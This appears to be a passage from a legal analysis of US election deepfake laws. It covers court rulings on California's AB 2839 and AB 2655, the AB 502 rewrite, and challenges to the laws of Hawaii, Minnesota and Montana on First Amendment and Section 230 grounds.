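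The act failed because Mendez found that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections. People harmed by a fake could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The state could also answer false speech with true speech, pay for public education about AI or encourage fact-checking. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and to Grok, an AI chatbot, as existing solutions that could work on a large scale. Mendez concluded that California had no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail.

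This is the least convincing part of the ruling. California's expert explained why corrections might come too late, and the order cites no evidence that Community Notes or Grok reach most voters in time. Neither can attach a correction to a telephone call. Still, strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, and Mendez found no sign that California had explored the alternatives before choosing a ban.

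Mendez suggested three ways to narrow the law:

- It could cover only false speech that causes a recognized legal harm, such as actual interference with voters, coercion or intimidation.
- It could cover only demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting.
- It could allow suits only by candidates whom unprotected false speech has actually harmed.

The second would come closest to covering the Biden robocall, because the call implied that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November. Mendez was not reviewing such a law, so he did not decide whether one would be constitutional.

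### Labels on jokes and on recordings

California argued that the plaintiffs had little to fear from AB 2839 because their work was satire and would not be mistaken for an authentic record. But the state had said earlier in the case that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for a real ad. Mendez found that people had believed the plaintiffs' work was real, so the law would apply to it unless it carried a label.

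That label had to stay on screen throughout a video, in type at least as large as any other text. On Kohls's video it would have filled the frame. California asked Mendez to review the requirement under the more lenient test courts use for campaign finance disclosures. He held that strict scrutiny applied, and had already found in 2024 that the label would fail the more lenient test too. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the rule on type size, but Mendez said the act would still single out satire for labels while leaving more harmful fakes unlabeled.

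His 2024 order was more favorable to labels in general. In it, he said that labeling requirements could be constitutional if the state tailored them narrowly enough, and he left one in force. It required audio-only recordings to carry a spoken label, on nearly the same schedule as New Hampshire's HB 1596 requires. Mendez thought this reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

In 2025 the judge struck down the audio rule as well. The rule was in a part of the act about candidates who publish fakes of themselves, and he saw no reason to require labels from them but not from others. He did not withdraw his earlier view that a spoken label is a modest burden, so a state that required the same label from everyone could still cite the 2024 order, although that order was only preliminary.

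In the 2025 order, Mendez also held AB 2839 unconstitutionally vague, an issue he had not needed to decide the year before. His example was a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please the candidate's supporters and offend everyone else, so its maker could not know whether it would harm the candidate's "electoral prospects". At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody was illegal.

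The 2024 injunction stopped the state from enforcing nearly all of AB 2839 against anyone, but the 2025 injunction protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. The later order is probably narrower because of *Trump v. CASA*, a June 2025 Supreme Court decision that limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs themselves need. Other satirists can cite Mendez's reasoning, as a federal judge in Hawaii did in January 2026, but they cannot enforce the 2025 injunction.

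### AB 2655 and Section 230

Mendez struck down the platform law under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts and expressly preempts conflicting state laws. Section 230 was enough to decide X and Rumble's claims because they faced liability for their users' posts. It does not protect Kohls when he publishes a video he made himself, so the case against AB 2839 depended on the First Amendment.

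On August 5, 2025, Mendez ruled from the bench that AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers. He reasoned that deciding whether to take down a post is a publisher's job and that adding a label is similar to editing. The duty to handle reports depended on the duties to remove and label posts, so it failed with them. It also conflicted with a second clause of Section 230, which protects services that give people technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. While the bill was pending, the state Senate's Judiciary Committee had warned that a challenge under Section 230 was likely.

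The judgment protects only X and Rumble. But California agreed with the three content creators, in the *Joint Stipulation Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), not to enforce the law against any online service covered by Section 230, including Facebook and YouTube, which had not sued. In return, the creators let the court leave their constitutional claims against AB 2655 undecided.

### The appeal

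California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on September 19, 2025. In January 2026 it asked the court to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. X Corp. quotes and answers the state's three main arguments in its brief.

California argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because it gives them no choice about what to remove. X replies that Section 230 forbids the state from dictating a publisher's decisions, and that platforms would still have to judge which posts meet the law's tests. X carries roughly 170 billion posts a year, and at least 866 people in the 2026 elections counted as candidates under the law.

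California also says that platforms only have to respond to reports, not monitor their users. X answers that Section 230 covers decisions about removing posts whether or not a platform monitors them. It adds that California's act does require monitoring, because platforms must look for copies of fakes they have already removed. Finally, California describes the platforms' duty as a general one to obey the law. X argues that if that were enough, any state could avoid Section 230 by passing a statute.

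X has the stronger argument under the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions. That court has repeatedly called the removal of users' posts a publishing activity, and it has applied Section 230 to statutory claims. California concedes that X is an online service and that the posts come from other people, so its appeal depends entirely on the meaning of "publisher".

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), a free-speech group, filed a brief supporting the platforms on Section 230. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represents Rumble, the Babylon Bee and Rickert, also asks the Ninth Circuit to hold that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. A First Amendment ruling would matter far more to other states than a Section 230 ruling, since it could apply to laws aimed at speakers as well as platforms.

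The two sides were still filing briefs in March 2026. Their questions to the Ninth Circuit concern only AB 2655, so the appeal does not directly test the ruling on AB 2839.

### The 2026 rewrite

California has since rewritten AB 2839 through AB 502, which Newsom signed on September 19, 2026. The new law took effect immediately so that it would apply to the November election. The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 61 votes to 17, according to GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026), which reproduces the text. CalMatters' successive summaries of the bill (2026) show that its main limits were added late. The version before the final round of amendments still had a 120-day period.

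| | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes of candidates covered | Those reasonably likely to harm reputation or electoral prospects | Those material to voters' decisions or to public confidence in the election |
| Period for fakes of candidates | 120 days before the election | 30 days before |
| Period for fakes of election officials and equipment | 120 days before to 60 days after | 30 days before to 38 days after |
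| Satire | Exempt if labeled | Exempt if labeled or if a reasonable person would recognize it as satire |
| Size of label on a video | At least as large as any other text | At least 4% of the display's height or width, whichever is less |
| Who can sue | Recipients, candidates and committees in the election, election officials | The person depicted, candidates and committees in the election, election officials |

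Several of these changes address Mendez's objections. The test now covers fakes that flatter a candidate as well as those that hurt one, which should weaken the charge of viewpoint discrimination. If a court finds no such discrimination, California could again ask for the comparison that *Moody* requires. The smaller label leaves room for the joke. AB 502 also expressly imposes no liability on online services, which avoids the conflict with Section 230.

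Other changes do less than they seem to. The new exemption for recognizable satire adds little, because the act already applied only to content that a reasonable person would think authentic. Satire that fools people still needs a label. The bill's text also lets candidates and committees sue over fakes of other people, although its official summary says that the person depicted can sue "instead" of a recipient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502*, an analysis of the bill, shows that candidates and committees already had that right under AB 2839. Mendez had suggested limiting suits to candidates who were actually harmed.

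The legislature did not adopt Mendez's other two suggestions either. AB 502 does not require proof that a fake interfered with voting, and it is not limited to lies about how to vote. It still bans fakes of an opponent, labeled or not, unless they are satire, and it still has separate rules for candidates and broadcasters. It may also be hard to predict what counts as "material" to a voter's decision, though courts apply similar tests in fraud cases. The act is clearly narrower than AB 2839, but a judge who followed Mendez's reasoning could still find that it restricts too much speech.

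AB 502 would cover a call like the Biden robocall more clearly than New Hampshire's law does. It applies to telephone messages and protects elected officials as well as candidates, so the president's name would not have to be on the ballot.

California also kept a more limited law from 2019. It bars deceptive media about a candidate within 60 days of an election unless the media is labeled, and it lets the candidate sue. The law was due to expire on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 502* (2025). The legislature extended it through AB 686, which became law on the same day as AB 502, according to LegiScan's *CA AB686* (2026). Because the 2019 law allows any labeled fake, it is closer than AB 502 to the kind of rule that Mendez said in 2024 might survive.

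## Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana in court, and the 2026 elections

Like California, Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota have had to defend their election deepfake laws in court. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, and another blocked Montana's in September, though only for the people who had sued. Minnesota can still enforce its law because courts there have rejected challenges on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

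### Hawaii and the risk of harm

Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 was a disclosure law with criminal penalties. It barred people from distributing materially deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" that it would hurt a candidate's reputation or chances, or change how people vote. The act covered realistic fakes, made with AI or other digital technology, that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot question. It applied in even-numbered years from the start of February until the November election, about nine months instead of the usual 90 days.

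The act exempted deepfakes that carried a label, but its labeling rules were strict. Video labels had to meet the same size and duration requirements as in California. Audio recordings needed a spoken label at the beginning and the end. Anyone who altered existing material also had to cite the original. The act had no exemption for satire.

The Babylon Bee, one of the plaintiffs in California, sued together with Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics to about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to publish AI-made images of Governor Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for both plaintiffs without a trial in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order came on January 30, three days before the restrictions were due to resume.

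Hawaii first argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing because no reasonable person would believe their satire, so the law did not threaten them with any injury. Park disagreed because people had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news and the state had never promised not to enforce the law against the plaintiffs. Even if it had, candidates and groups representing "voters likely to be deceived" could still sue under the law.

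Park then applied strict scrutiny, because the act regulated speech about particular subjects and gave broadcasters and online services exemptions that other speakers lacked. Unlike Judge Mendez in California, she did not find that the law discriminated by viewpoint on its face, since it covered fakes that helped a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one. But she expected it to discriminate in practice, because candidates would not sue over fakes that helped them. California's 2026 rewrite, which also covers flattering fakes, could face the same objection.

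Park applied strict scrutiny to the act despite its label provision, relying on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision. Under that decision, even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. If other courts agree, disclosure laws will have to pass the same test as prohibitions.

The act also did not fit the exceptions for defamation and fraud, because it required only a risk of harm that Park called "speculative and unquantifiable."

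### The dispute between the experts

Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, so the outcome depended on whether the state could do that without restricting speech. Hawaii's expert argued, as California's had, that political deepfakes are hard to forget and spread too fast for corrections to keep up. The plaintiffs' expert answered that the same is true of written misinformation, and cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced engagement with false posts.

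Park found that counter-speech appeared to be a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence". This part of her order is weak because she had noted earlier that a judge does not weigh evidence when ruling without a trial, and because a correction that reduces engagement with a fake may still come too late for people who have already voted. A stronger reason for her conclusion is that the state had the burden of proof and had not shown that it considered any alternative before passing the act.

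The two experts disagreed less about media literacy. Hawaii's expert agreed that people with stronger media skills and more political knowledge are more likely to recognize deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching those skills would take more resources than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. But Hawaii's expert had said only that education would help, not that it would work as well as a ban.

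Hawaii also had other laws it could use, including one that prohibits knowingly spreading false information about the time, date, place or means of voting. The state offered no evidence that such laws were inadequate. The false-information law might not cover a call like the Biden robocall, which misled voters about the effect of voting in the primary rather than about when or where to vote.

Park also found the act overbroad and too vague. It was overbroad because its unconstitutional applications outweighed its legitimate ones. The act did not define "digital technology", which could include the most minor edit to a photograph, and the state's lawyer conceded that it covered a private message seen by one person. It was too vague because speakers had to estimate the risk that a post would sway voters, and officials would then make the same estimate, influenced by their own political biases.

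The injunction permanently bars state officials from enforcing Act 191. Park did not limit it to the Bee and O'Brien, and did not discuss *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court decision that probably narrowed Mendez's second injunction. The order is not addressed to the candidates and voters' groups whom the act allowed to sue, but any who sued would have to persuade a court that Park was wrong.

### Minnesota's law survives on procedure

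In 2023 Minnesota made it a crime, under section 609.771 of its criminal code, to disseminate a deepfake that a person "knows or reasonably should know" is one, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The fake must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it". The law originally applied in the 90 days before an election. In 2024 the legislature added the absentee voting period and the 90 days before a party's nominating convention. It also required state and local candidates who break the law to forfeit the nomination or office.

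Christopher Kohls, whose Kamala Harris parody video led to the California case, also challenged Minnesota's law. His co-plaintiff was Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Elon Musk's copy of the video. Judge Laura Provinzino denied them a preliminary injunction in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court, upheld the denial on February 9, 2026.

The appeals court held that Kohls lacked standing because he had labeled his video a parody. According to the opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a labeled parody is not a deepfake under the statute, since nobody could reasonably take it as fact. Kohls also argued that the law would discourage others from sharing his work. The court answered that users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times and that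 Kohls had no evidence of lost income.

The video that helped defeat California's law fell outside Minnesota's. The Eighth Circuit's interpretation protects satirists who label their work, but only while the label stays attached. Musk and Franson both shared the video without its parody notice, and the court accepted that Franson's repost was arguably a crime.

Franson therefore had standing, but she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for. She pointed to the 2024 amendments, but the court said they changed only the timing and the penalties, and that her unexplained delay was enough to refuse emergency relief.

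The judges did not uphold the law, and they declined to give the guidance on the constitutional question that the plaintiffs' lawyer said at the hearing the plaintiffs wanted. They left Provinzino free to consider a permanent injunction, and Franson's delay need not count against that request in the same way. On March 9, 2026, the plaintiffs petitioned for a rehearing by the full Eighth Circuit, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page kept by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents them. The Liberty Justice Center (2026) filed a brief supporting the petition.

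X Corp. filed its own suit against the Minnesota law in 2025. That July, the court paused X's constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit decided the Kohls appeal, but let X proceed with its argument that Section 230 overrides the state law (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025).

Provinzino rejected that argument on December 2, 2025, without deciding what Section 230 means. The Minnesota law punishes only those who intend to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had offered no evidence that it ever distributes deepfakes with that intent. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her remark that X "is agnostic about a user's motivation". Although X lost the motion, this reasoning implies that a platform that merely hosts a deepfake faces little risk of liability under the statute.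 California's AB 2655, by contrast, imposed duties on platforms regardless of their intent. The ruling did not address X's First Amendment claim.

### Montana's mailers

The Montana case is the only one of the three in which someone had tried to use the law. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, runs a political committee called Accountability in State Government, which mails voters flyers about politicians' voting records. Before the 2026 primary, it used AI to make flyers showing candidates wearing pronoun pins and holding pride flags. Another showed a candidate, who had voted for a higher gas tax, holding a pump that spewed money, with the price listed as an "Arm" and a "Leg".

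Three candidates complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, under a 2025 law, SB 25. *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026) describes its terms. The law covers AI-generated or synthetic content that shows someone doing something that "did not occur in reality", or that gives a fundamentally different impression from the original. The maker must have intended to "injure the reputation" of the candidate or party shown, or to "otherwise deceive a voter". The restrictions apply for 60 days before voting begins, to people working in "an official election capacity", which the law does not define. It exempts satire and parody but does not define them either.

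A sponsor can publish such content if a label discloses, in the state's wording, that the image has been "significantly edited by artificial intelligence" and shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". A candidate or party can sue for up to $10,000 without proving loss. A complaint to the commissioner can lead to a civil penalty, then a misdemeanor and eventually a felony charge.

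In April, Gallus wrote to the committee that he was investigating and set a deadline for its reply. Bartel and the committee sued on May 6. On August 20, the day before the hearing on their request for an injunction, Gallus declared the mailers satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from Bartel's lawyers, quotes his finding that the "humorous or outlandish images" fell "squarely" within the exemption.

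The satire exemption worked, and the complaints produced no penalty. But Bartel waited four months for an answer to one of them, a complaint dated April 20 about a picture of a gas pump, and by then the primary was over. An opponent can cause a campaign considerable trouble even with a complaint that fails.

### Why Montana's label rule failed

Gallus's declaration did not end the case. One of Bartel's lawyers told KTVQ that the declaration covered only the three complaints, not anything that might happen later (*Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*). Judge Susan Watters agreed that the dispute was not over and granted a preliminary injunction on September 16. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that she considered the plaintiffs' fear of enforcement legitimate because of the earlier complaints and Gallus's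 own actions.

According to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, Watters reasoned that the law restricts speech by content and viewpoint, so it must pass strict scrutiny. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but concluded that the law is not narrowly tailored to it. Because this was a preliminary ruling, she decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win.

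Montana's disclosure law let everybody publish, which might make it seem safer than a prohibition, but officials still had to judge an ad's message before they knew whether the law applied. The law did not require a label on every ad made with AI. The duty depended on what the ad showed and what its maker meant by it.

The plaintiffs also objected to the wording they would have had to print. A reader who sees "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful" on a flyer about a gas tax could easily conclude that the candidate never voted for the tax. A label saying only that AI made the picture would not cast doubt on the vote, but under Park's reasoning it would still be compelled speech.

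Monforton and Schulman called Montana's law harsher than the two that courts had already struck down. California's law required malice and Hawaii's required recklessness, while Montana's applied even if a distributor only should have known the content was a deepfake. Montana's law also depended on the maker's intent, regardless of the result, so a mailer that misled nobody could still violate it. Monforton and Schulman pointed to the state's existing law against interfering with or coercing voters as a less restrictive alternative.

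The finding of viewpoint discrimination is debatable. The words "injure the reputation" single out criticism, but "otherwise deceive a voter" could also cover a fake that flatters a candidate. Park found no viewpoint discrimination on the face of Hawaii's law for much the same reason. A higher court could follow her reasoning in the Montana case and still apply strict scrutiny, because the law singles out political content.

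Watters cited *Trump v. CASA* and limited her order to Bartel and his committee. Everyone else in Montana still had to follow the law during the autumn campaign, including its requirement to label AI-made pictures of candidates.

### What the cases have in common

| | Hawaii | Minnesota | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of law | Disclosure law | Prohibition | Disclosure law |
| State of mind | Recklessness about the risk of harm | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake, and meant to injure a candidate or influence the election | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake; its maker meant to injure a reputation or deceive a voter |
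| Satire | No exemption | Labeled parody is outside the definition | Exempt, but not defined |
| Ruling on the First Amendment | Unconstitutional | None | Probably unconstitutional |
| Whom the court protected | Everyone, from enforcement by state officials | Nobody | The two plaintiffs |

Every judge who has reached the First Amendment question has accepted that a state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but has held that the law regulated speech by its content and was not narrowly tailored. Judges Mendez and Park also objected that the laws punished a mere likelihood or risk of harm and that speakers could not tell what was illegal. The judges disagreed about whether the laws discriminated by viewpoint but agreed that they were not narrowly tailored, which suggests that a state would gain little by removing viewpoint discrimination alone.

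Minnesota's different result is little evidence that its law is better written, because the Eighth Circuit never considered whether the statute violates the First Amendment. One of the court's own precedents is also a problem for the state. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), which Bartel's lawyers cited in Montana, the court struck down Minnesota's ban on knowingly false statements about ballot questions. Minnesota's best argument is that its deepfake law is narrower, because a speaker must intend to affect an election and the fake must pass for a real recording.

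The choice of plaintiffs has also helped the challengers. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute brought cases in California, Minnesota and Montana, and Alliance Defending Freedom represented the Babylon Bee in California and Hawaii. Their clients made or shared satire. No court has yet ruled on one of these laws in a case about a fake meant to pass as real, like the Biden robocall, so judges have considered such fakes only as hypotheticals.

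### The laws of 2026

Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont passed their first election deepfake laws in 2026, after Mendez's final ruling on AB 2839 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in 2025. The Vermont Senate committee that considered the state's bill, S.23, has a copy of that ruling in its file, in a document dated January 16, 2026, two weeks before the Hawaii decision.

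None of the five states has to follow the rulings from California, Hawaii or Montana. All three came from trial courts in the Ninth Circuit, and the five states belong to five other federal circuits. But their own federal appeals courts may also rule against deepfake laws. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, struck down Ohio's laws against false campaign statements in 2016. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, found that a North Carolina law against false and derogatory statements about candidates was probably unconstitutional. Bartel's lawyers cited both decisions.

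A state can answer some of the objections by requiring actual harm, defining satire, choosing a short and neutral label, and letting only the person depicted sue. It can't easily avoid the objection that its law is content-based, because a law about election deepfakes has to identify speech about elections. Louisiana chose a disclosure law after its governor's earlier vetoes, but that does not resolve the objections either, since Hawaii and Montana had disclosure laws too.

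A legislature could do more to defend its law by gathering evidence before it votes, since Mendez and Park both faulted the states for lacking it. If a state had tested corrections against realistic fakes and found that the corrections came too late, it could offer the court evidence that California and Hawaii did not have.
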